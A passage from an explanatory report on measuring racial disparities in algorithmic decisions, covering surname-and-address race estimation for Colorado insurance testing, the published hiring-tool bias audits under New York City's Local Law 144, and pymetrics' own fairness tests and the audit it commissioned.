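An older method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), omits the first name.

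Suppose an applicant's surname belongs to Black people 40% of the time and to White people 60% of the time. The first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and the share of all Black people who live in the applicant's neighborhood is three times the share of all White people who do. The odds that the applicant is Black are:

(40 ÷ 60) × 2 × 3 = 4 to 1, or 80%

A neighborhood can have this threefold ratio without being mostly Black. In a region with six White residents for every Black one, a neighborhood that is one-third Black would have it.

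The independence assumption is often false. For example, relatives who share a surname tend to live near each other. If the applicant's first name is equally common among Black and White people within this neighborhood, it adds no information about race once the address is known. BIFSG would then have counted the same evidence twice, and the correct odds would be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The method also needs names in its reference tables. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that Hispanic voters are about 17% of Florida voters whose surnames are in the table and 36% of those whose surnames are not. An insurer that dropped unmatched applicants would lose Hispanic applicants disproportionately.

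### How often the individual guess is right

Researchers can check the method in states that ask voters for their race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared BIFSG's most probable race with self-reported race for more than 38 million registered voters in six southern states. The share classified correctly was:

| Self-reported race | Men | Women |
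|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, because White voters make up most of the total. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race inference for fair lending, reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter data. That rate covers all voters, so it is a poor guide to the method's accuracy for Asian women. Dasanaike also knew the racial makeup of each voter's census block, a very small area. An insurer that knows only a ZIP code would probably do worse.

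Much of the difference between men and women comes from marriage. When a Hispanic woman marries a White man and takes his surname, the method tends to classify her as White. In North Carolina, where old voter files preserve earlier surnames, Dasanaike classified the same women under both names. Among Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a man of another race, accuracy was 10.9% with the current surname and 50.6% with the earlier one. For Asian women, it rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. Using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy for women whose partners were of their own race, so the married name is probably the cause.

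Estimates of race can be accurate in total even when they are poor for individuals. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied BIFSG to about 148 million US tax returns. It gave only 4.4% of taxpayers a probability of 90% or more of being Black, but the average probability was 12.2%, which matched the Black share of the US population. A regulator mostly needs to know the difference in outcomes between groups, and BIFSG's ability to estimate that difference depends more on which people it misclassifies than on how many.

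### Why the estimated gap can be wrong

A tester who has probabilities for each person's race can estimate the gap between racial groups in two ways. One is to assign each person to their most likely group and compare the groups as if the labels were true. Testers often add a threshold, such as 80%, and drop anyone whose probabilities all fall below it. The other way is to count each person fractionally toward every group, so that an applicant with an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being White counts as 0.8 of a person in the Black average and 0.2 in the White average.

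*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each method fails. Its examples use two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group A and 30 from a disadvantaged group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The tester knows only where people live, so the likeliest-group method labels everyone in the rich neighborhood A and everyone in the poor one B. In the table below, the first two lending policies come from the paper and the third reverses the second. The gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

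| Lending policy | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich: approve 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor: approve 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich: approve 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor: approve 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The weighted estimate is exact under the first policy because neighbors get the same treatment regardless of group. In general, it is unbiased in a large sample if the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same name and address information. Weighting understates the gap if group B does worse than its neighbors in group A, as under the third policy, and overstates it if group B does better.

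This condition would hold automatically for a model that used only the information in the proxy. But an insurer's model also uses things like credit history and health, which can differ by race among people with similar names on the same street. If those differences lead to more denials for Black applicants than for their White neighbors, the weighted estimate will be too small.

Labeling people by their most likely group creates a further error. The method exaggerates the gap if people of the same race both get worse outcomes in neighborhoods where group B is more common and, within each neighborhood, group B does at least as well as the group A neighbors who share its label. If both patterns are reversed, it understates the gap. If only one is reversed, the result depends on which is stronger. Under the third policy, group B does worse than its group A neighbors, which alone would shrink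 the estimate, but outcomes differ so much between neighborhoods that the method reports a gap of 54 points instead of 30.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. Public mortgage files omit names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant the most likely race overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting by the probability of each race understated them.

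The size of the overstatement depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. A lower threshold gave a better answer in these data only because two errors happened to offset each other, and the researchers warn against relying on that. If the choice of threshold is left open, a firm that tests itself can change the reported gap without changing its model.

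### Estimated race in a regression

Colorado's draft would have put estimated race into its regressions as "dummy variables", which equal 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The draft doesn't explain how to turn probabilities into ones and zeros, but the natural reading is that each applicant gets a single race. Xin and colleagues analyze the effects of doing this.

With misclassified labels, the coefficient for a group becomes a mixture of the true effects for everyone who carries that group's label. For two groups and no control variables, if the labeling errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome:

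estimated gap = (share of those labeled Black who are Black − share of those labeled White who are Black) × true gap

Suppose 80% of the applicants labeled Black and 5% of those labeled White are Black. A true approval gap of six points would then appear as (0.80 − 0.05) × 6 = 4.5 points. Colorado's draft ends the test when the gap is below five points, so an insurer with a true gap of six would stop testing. A larger sample would not help, because the labeling errors would still shrink the gap.

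In practice, errors in estimated race are usually related to the outcome being studied. Xin and colleagues linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The errors in estimated race varied with each ZIP code's racial makeup and economic conditions, and they remained correlated with premiums after the researchers added controls. Using estimated race could therefore make a gap look smaller or larger than it was. This correlation is not surprising, because the race estimates and the premiums in these data both depend on address.

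Earlier studies also disagree on whether proxies overstate or understate racial gaps. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage research from 2014 and 2018 in which BISG exaggerated the gaps, and a 2024 study of loan approvals in which it understated them. The 2024 study used photographs to establish race. Insurers and regulators therefore have to allow for the possibility that the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one they find with BIFSG.

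Statisticians have tried to correct the error with further assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a method called BIRDiE and applies it to US tax data to study who claims the mortgage interest deduction. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded factors. Married surnames can violate this assumption, because women who marry outside their racial group may differ from other women in it. Dasanaike found that such methods, particularly BIRDiE, nearly doubled the gap in party registration between Asian men and women.

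Dasanaike also gives a formula for the damage that married surnames do to a weighted estimate, leaving aside women of other races whom the method counts in the group:

bias = [m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) ÷ (m aₘ + (1 − m) aₒ)] × δ

Here m is the share of women in the group who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability aₘ of belonging to the group, and gives the other women in the group an average of aₒ. The difference δ is the average outcome of the other women minus the average outcome of the women with such surnames.

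For Asian women in the six states, m is about 13%. If aₒ were 0.60 and aₘ were 0.15, the bracketed term would be about 0.09. If an insurer then approved Asian women with such surnames ten percentage points more often than other Asian women, the estimated approval rate for Asian women would be about 0.9 points too low. An error of that size could matter near a five-point threshold, but it would not create a large gap on its own.

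### Bounding the gap

Kallus and colleagues ask how much an outside tester can learn about racial gaps in outcomes without such assumptions. The tester has one dataset with names, addresses and outcomes, and another, such as the census, with names, addresses and race, but neither has both race and outcomes. Kallus and colleagues prove that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, many different gaps are consistent with the same two datasets.

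An insurer might approve 70 of 100 applicants who share a name and neighborhood, of whom 60 are Black and 40 are White. Between 30 and 60 of those approved must be Black, since only 40 applicants are White and only 60 are Black. If 30 are Black, the insurer approved half the Black applicants and all the White ones. If 60 are Black, it approved all the Black applicants and a quarter of the White ones. The White approval rate could be anywhere from 50 percentage points above the Black rate to 75 below it.

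Better proxies narrow the range of possible approval rates. If 99 of the 100 applicants were Black, the approval rate for Black applicants would have to be between 69.7% and 70.7%. Kallus and colleagues combine such limits across all names and places to find the narrowest range of racial gaps that the data allow. A range that excludes zero is strong evidence of a gap, because it holds however race and outcomes are related among applicants with the same name and place.

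With names and addresses as proxies, though, the range can be too wide to use. Elzayn and colleagues report that they could not tell from these bounds whether the government audited Black taxpayers in their tax data more or less often than others. They therefore added two assumptions about direction and checked them against records where race was known.

Let B equal 1 if a taxpayer is Black, b be the BIFSG probability of being Black, and Y equal 1 if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited the return. The first estimate is the weighted gap. For the second, the researchers fitted a straight line to audits against b and read off the difference between b = 0 and b = 1. In a large sample with accurate probabilities:

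weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

line gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black taxpayers are audited more often. The covariance in the line formula is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often, perhaps because they live in poorer neighborhoods. If both covariances are positive on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If one is positive and the other negative, both estimates err in the same direction, and the true gap lies outside the range between them.

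To check the signs of the two covariances, the US Treasury matched taxpayers to North Carolina voter records by name and address, which gave about 2.5 million records with self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, with p-values below 0.01. Reweighting the sample to resemble the whole country gave similar results.

For 2014 returns, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else. Because the IRS audited only about 0.5% of returns, that gap means Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race or use it to select returns. Estimating race from neighborhood alone, or excluding the 27% of returns that lacked a usable name or address, left the results largely unchanged.

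The method was less reliable for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The researchers could not confirm the sign of the second covariance for this group, and in the North Carolina records the true gap was slightly larger than the method's upper bound. The method's assumptions can therefore fail for part of a population even when they hold for the whole. The line estimate can also be useless when the proxy is weak. For the third lending policy in the earlier table, it gives an impossible gap of 135 points.

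### The dispute over proxy error

Insurers and their advisers have cited BIFSG's errors to argue against Colorado's approach. *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, says that estimating every applicant's race this way "introduces a significant error rate into the analysis" and that the Division might not keep BIFSG in a final rule. *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, points out that some people identify with several races or an uncommon one, and that BIFSG will misclassify some applicants.

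The validation studies support the factual claim and also show that the error can harm a firm. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used BISG to support a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify a penalty of that size, and Chen and colleagues later showed how such guesses can inflate the estimated gap between racial groups.

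But a group comparison can still be possible when the error rate for individuals is high. The tax study found a large gap even though its proxy rarely gave a taxpayer a high probability of being Black, and it reported the gap as a range. A Colorado insurer could report the same two estimates for its denials. If both exceeded five points and the sign conditions held, the misclassification of individual applicants would be a weak defense. If one was two points and the other nine, the insurer could fairly argue that the evidence was inconclusive.

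The conditions still need to be checked against known race, which Colorado's draft did not require. Colorado is not among Dasanaike's six states with usable voter files. A national insurer could match its customers in Florida or Georgia to voter files and assume that the same pattern holds in Colorado, but an insurer with customers only in Colorado could not. Even with full names and addresses, the tax researchers could match only 47% of North Carolina taxpayers, and they had far more records than any life insurer in Colorado would.

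The objection is therefore stronger against the draft's design than against estimating race. The draft names BIFSG but doesn't specify which reference tables to use or how to classify people. The American Academy of Actuaries warned in 2023 that switching between the 2010 and 2020 census, or assigning each person a single race instead of using probabilities, could change the conclusion about whether an insurer discriminates. In Chen and colleagues' mortgage data, using probabilities understated the racial disparity, while assigning a single race exaggerated it. A final rule could specify these choices in advance and require firms to estimate the disparity both ways.

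### Alternatives to guessing

The simplest alternative is to ask applicants their race. Mortgage lenders already do this, which is why researchers could test the proxies on 17 million applications. Chen and colleagues note that other lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and not to make the decision. Self-reports avoid the errors caused by married surnames and let people with mixed backgrounds describe themselves. However, some applicants won't answer, and those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to.

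However, a firm needs answers from only some people. Elzayn and colleagues show that a firm can use a sample with known race to check whether BIFSG's probabilities are too high or too low, and that a simple linear correction then removes much of the resulting bias. An insurer could survey some of its applicants and use their answers to adjust the estimates for the rest. The survey would need enough people from each group, and the accuracy of the correction would depend on the quality of the sample.

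A trusted third party could hold the race data instead. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a firewalled environment, excluded information about voting and party, and gave the other researchers anonymized results. An insurer could likewise send names and decisions to an outside body and receive only group totals. Gen Re treats the need for an outside vendor to estimate race as a burden of Colorado's mandate. If the regulator chose the vendor, the firm being tested would also no longer choose the method. But the insurer would have to send sensitive records outside the company, and somebody would have to pay for the work.

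European Union data protection law is stricter, generally forbidding the processing of data about racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring tools and systems that price life and health insurance. A provider may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing makes the exception poorly suited to third-party testing. A provider that has never collected race data must also still choose, like an insurer in Colorado, between asking people and estimating their race.

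## What the published hiring audits show

New York City keeps no public register of the audits that employers post under Local Law 144, so researchers have had to search websites one at a time. Two teams that did this on a large scale found few audits, many of which contain figures that a reader can't check or can't connect to the employer that posted them.

### Missing audits and null compliance

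For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections. They ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

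These figures don't give a citywide rate, because the sample came from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top 100 internship providers, plus some whose audits the researchers already knew about. The students' search also missed two audits that the emails to employers uncovered. Because the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that an employer sends to candidates later. They clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, often without finding one.

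A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it posted somewhere obscure or chose not to publish. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because the employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, so anywhere from zero to 95% of the 267 could have violated the duty to post one.

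The employers' own answers don't settle the matter. Of the 26 that completed a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behavior without producing an audit. Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, points out in *New Research* that it is unclear how anyone outside a company would find out if a hiring manager relied mainly on a tool the company describes as just one of several factors.

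In *Bias audit laws*, Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024) think the small number of audits is more likely to reflect the law's narrow scope than widespread violations. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells such audits, and they argue from the wording of the rules, without data on which tools employers use. They also say that an employer could save money by breaking the law. One that uses a tool for one week a year might be fined $13,000 for having no audit and giving no notice, while an audit could cost much more.

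A published audit doesn't prove that the law applied to the tool. In Paramount's *Harver Pymetrics Final Audit Summary* (2023), the auditor declines to say whether the tool is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), the kind the law covers. The accounting firm PwC published its *Independent bias audit* (2026) while reserving the right to argue that its tool is not an AEDT. The number of published audits is therefore not a measure of how many employers the law covers or how many break it.

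### The largest collection of audits

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found only five companies' audit results (*NYC AI Audit Law*, 2023). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 44 reports through early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The six researchers, two of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. When they found an audit on an auditor's site, they looked there for others.

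Because one report can cover several tools or jobs, the team counted each distinct combination of organization, vendor, auditor, year, tool and job as one audit, which gave 116 audits by 11 auditors. They copied the results into a common format, partly with software and partly by hand, and checked every entry against the original document. When a published selection rate didn't match the published counts, they kept both as published.

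During the study, employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The organizations behind the other 12 may have missed the yearly deadline or stopped using the tool.

No later collection of this kind was known as of early December 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the ACLU's crowd-sourced tracker as active. In a review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

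### How many ratios are below four-fifths

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' findings seem very different, with only nine of the 386 ratios in their sample's 13 distinct reports below 0.8. They give the share above the threshold as 96%, though by their own counts it is almost 98%.

The two results are compatible because one team counted audits and the other counted individual ratios. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, shows how much the two counts can differ. HireVue sells video interviews and assessments to employers, and one part of the audit covers its test of applicants' adaptability. Excluding the comparison groups, this part has 14 ratios. Thirteen are 0.89 or higher, and the other is 0.79, for a group of 63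 women of two or more races. So 93% of these ratios are above 0.8, but the audit still counts as one with a ratio below 0.8.

A rough calculation shows that the studies' totals can fit together in the same way. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial groups and 14 combinations of the two. That leaves 20 ratios after removing the comparison group from each of the three breakdowns. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

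1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56, or 56%

The ratios in real audits are not independent, many audits omit small groups, and the two studies examined different sets of audits. Even so, the calculation shows that rare low ratios, spread across many audits, can produce a figure close to 53%.

For the same reason, 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. An audit with 20 ratios has 20 chances to include a low one, and some of the groups are small enough that chance alone could produce one. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate results, 23% of the results contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the low results, a non-White group had less than four-fifths of a White group's rate. The rest followed no clear pattern.

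### Ratios above 1

Fifty-four percent of the audits reported a ratio above 1. The city's formula can't produce such a ratio, because the auditor must divide by the highest rate of any group. Most of these audits came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and covered HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer or Burlington.

DCI calculates ratios separately for each employer's use of a tool and then averages them. It needs the same comparison group throughout, so it picks one with a high selection rate and enough applicants across employers. Other groups can therefore have higher selection rates than the comparison group.

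A published ratio can disagree with the selection rates it is supposed to compare. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), which the retailer Burlington posted, reports a selection rate of 50% for 16 men of two or more races and 79% for White women, the comparison group. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.63, but the published ratio is 1.67. The likely reason is that the two rates are averages over different sets of employers, because DCI counts a group at an employer only if at least three of its members passed and at least three failed. If all 16 men applied to one employer, a ratio of 1.67 would mean that White women there had a selection rate of about 30%.

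Comparing people only with others who applied to the same employer avoids making the tool look unfair to a group that mostly applied to selective employers. But it also means readers cannot recalculate the ratio from the published rates, as DCI warns. Averaging can also hide a problem at one employer. DCI uses a geometric average, so ratios of 0.60 at one employer and 1.67 at another average to 1.00.

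The choice of comparison group can also keep ratios above 0.8. Pfizer's document includes a test of agreeableness, for which DCI compared each combination of race and sex with Black women, who had a selection rate of 62%. The lowest ratio in that table is 0.87. Dividing by the highest rate, 76% for Asian women, gives lower ratios:

| Group | Selection rate | Published ratio | Approximate ratio to Asian women's rate |
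|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 76% | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 62% | 1.00 (comparison group) | 0.82 |
| Black men | 59% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Women of two or more races | 58% | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The last column is approximate because the published rates are averages. Even so, two groups that appear to be above four-fifths would probably fall below it under the city's formula.

Burlington's audit also shows that the ratios depend on the employer's cutoff. HireVue's assessment sorts applicants into a top, middle and bottom tier. The ratio for Asian men is 1.07 if an employer rejects only the bottom tier and 0.74 if it advances only the top one. DCI cautions that the cutoffs in its tables may not match the ones employers use.

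### Pooled, repeated and artificial data

Gerchick and colleagues also found results that appeared identical in audits posted by different employers. They call these "silent duplicates". The matching entries had the same tool, demographic group and number of applicants, and usually the same ratio and dates. All were in DCI's audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to have published some results from the same analyses.

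This can be legal because the city lets employers pool their data. But it means the 116 audits are not 116 independent measurements, and one auditor's methods can strongly affect an overall figure such as the 54%.

Pooling also makes an audit less informative about the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. DCI's audits for Pfizer and Burlington combine applicants from several employers nationwide, so someone applying to Pfizer in New York sees the tool's combined results for a group of unnamed companies. This nationwide pooling fits Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's suspicion that some audits used data from outside New York.

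About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in another 9%. Test data can be useful. Hilliard and colleagues note that workplace psychologists commonly try a tool on participants who state their race and sex before an employer starts using it. But some audits used scores from a random number generator. In a large sample of random scores, about half of every group scores above the median, so the ratios come out near 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

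Some firms made strong claims based on weak data. One audit that relied entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". A different auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

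The ratios cover only applicants who state their race and sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. Suppose an auditor knows of n applicants in a group, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between two limits:

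s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, another 100 applicants are of unknown race, and the comparison rate is 0.5. The published ratio is 1. If all 100 unknown applicants belonged to the group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 to 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Other assumptions narrow the range:

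| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group; the tool may have selected any number | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 25 belong to the group; the tool may have selected any number of them | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Any number belong to the group; the tool selected 50 of the 100 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 25 belong to the group; the tool selected them at the same rate as known members | 1.00 | 1.00 |

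Under the first assumption, 70% of the ratios in the collection could be below 0.8. This figure depends heavily on small groups. In Pfizer's adaptability audit, race was unknown for 190 applicants and known for 10,670. If all 190 were White, the ratio for White applicants could fall only from 0.98 to 0.93. If all 190 were people of two or more races, a group with 300 known members, that group's ratio could fall from 0.94 to 0.58.

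Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. Under that assumption, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. The table's second row fits this assumption if the group made up a quarter of known applicants.

The second assumption is more plausible, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. But Gerchick and colleagues doubt it too, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do. The 28% is also still a worst case for outcomes, because it allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group concerned. If the tool treated unknown and known members of each group alike, the published ratios would be correct. The 70% and 28% therefore show how many of the ratios are uncertain, not how many tools have a true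 ratio below 0.8.

Employers could reduce this uncertainty without asking anyone's race. They know which applicants the tool selected, including those whose race is unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for that group. In the table's third row, knowing that the tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants whose race is unknown narrows the range from 0.50–1.50 to 0.67–1.33.

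### PwC's audit from 2026

PwC's audit, completed in May 2026, shows that some of these problems continue. It covered more than 83,000 applicants whose race was known, and Asian applicants had the lowest published ratio, 0.81. About 70% of them passed, compared with 86% of White applicants, so they failed about twice as often (30% versus 14%). Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in a sample this large, but an employer that looked only for ratios below 0.8 would not flag it.

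PwC excluded applicants of unknown sex or race without reporting how many there were, although the city's rule requires that number. The totals imply that the racial comparison left out at least 3,668 people of known sex. If half of those people were Asian, as among applicants of known race, the ratio would drop below 0.8 only if fewer than 40% of them had passed. That seems unlikely, so missing data are probably a smaller problem here, unless PwC excluded many more applicants than the totals imply.

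PwC had not yet deployed the tool and used its own past applications for the audit. It doesn't explain whether the auditor ran the new tool on those applications or used the results of earlier screening. If the auditor used the earlier results, the ratios would describe PwC's previous hiring process.

### Whether employers withhold bad audits

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish favorable audits and keep unfavorable ones private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. The researchers identified one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not reply when they asked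 why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

Employers have a motive not to publish a low ratio. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines for daily violations could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Because a published low ratio could help the plaintiff, a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. This motive has probably weakened since federal agencies retreated from disparate impact enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

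The published documents alone can't prove that employers withhold bad audits. For example, if researchers found 20 audits, two of them with at least one low ratio, employers might have commissioned only those 20, and 10% of audited tools would have a low ratio. But employers might instead have commissioned 100 audits and withheld 80 that had low ratios, which would make the true share 82%.

Mostly high ratios can also have other causes. An employer may fix or abandon a tool before the official audit. Pooling can average out a low ratio, artificial data can produce ratios near 1, and the 2% exclusion removes small groups, whose ratios vary most. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios under that exclusion. More than half of the audits in the larger collection contain a ratio below 0.8, so employers don't withhold every unfavorable result. The auditors' accounts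 and the incentives make some selective publication likely, but nobody can estimate how much without knowing how many audits employers commissioned.

### What the researchers recommend

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Several would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would file audits with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Employers would also keep old versions online in a standard, machine-readable format. Auditors would explain how they pooled data, report uncertainty from missing information, and measure gaps across the whole range of scores. They would also get more access to the tools, cover more protected groups, such as older and disabled people, and follow clear guidelines when declaring an overall result. Employers would disclose who reviews the audit and how they act on it. The last is active enforcement,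 including a requirement to register an audit before using a covered tool.

A public archive would keep audits from disappearing but wouldn't reveal the ones that employers never file. Registration would help only if employers couldn't exempt themselves. Wright and colleagues would therefore require an audit of any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the output. This would remove much of the uncertainty behind null compliance, but it would also require audits of tools that have little influence on hiring.

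They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This would give a bad audit direct consequences, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to hide or manipulate one. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbor, or legal protection, to employers that publish audits under a local law. Such protection would give employers less reason to withhold results, though a broad version could make it harder for rejected applicants to sue.

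None of these measures would catch a company that gave its auditor false or selective data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that auditors depend on what the audited company provides. They want regulators to choose a small percentage of audited systems at random and run each one together with its developers and auditors, to check that the data match how the system behaves.

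## Comparing a vendor's own tests with its real decisions

An outsider can compare a vendor's test results with its tool's real decisions only if the vendor shares its records, and few vendors do. The hiring-software company pymetrics is an exception. It tested every model for racial gaps before delivery, paid university researchers to inspect that process, and later gave other researchers its models' recommendations on more than three million people. Neither the company nor the auditors it paid found a gap of concern. The later researchers looked at each job separately and found a gap of concern for Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs they could test.

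### How the company tested its models

People who apply for a job through pymetrics play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each job, the employer has a group of its successful employees, usually 50 to 100, play the same games. Pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish those employees from a sample of other players. The model scores applicants by how closely they resemble the employees.

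*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics tested a model before delivering it. The company ran the model on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each protected group. It divided the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's at two cutoffs, one that rejected the bottom 50% of scores and one that rejected the bottom 70%. The model had to reach a ratio of 0.8 at both. If no version did, the company could ask the employer to reconsider which employees counted as successful, or abandon the model. This requirement was stricter than New York City's law, which sets no minimum ratio.

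### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Four researchers at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. They wrote the resulting paper with four pymetrics employees, but they state that the company did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The company paid the university, not the researchers personally, before it received the findings. The researchers could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

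The auditors inspected the code and documentation for seven completed models. The company had picked five at random from its recent work. It included a sixth because the client had requested extensive changes to the fairness test, and it supplied the full data for the seventh. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model through the test by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. However, the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard.

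The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within a scope they had agreed with the company in advance. They did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine combinations of race and sex, or ask whether the games predict job performance. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

The auditors were unsure whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job. Pymetrics matched the group to applicants by language, device and sometimes region, but not by occupation. The auditors thought this concern was limited because the company said it retested its models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. Their audit is therefore good evidence that the company followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure kept ratios above 0.8 once employers began using the models.

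### The same rule applied to real applicants

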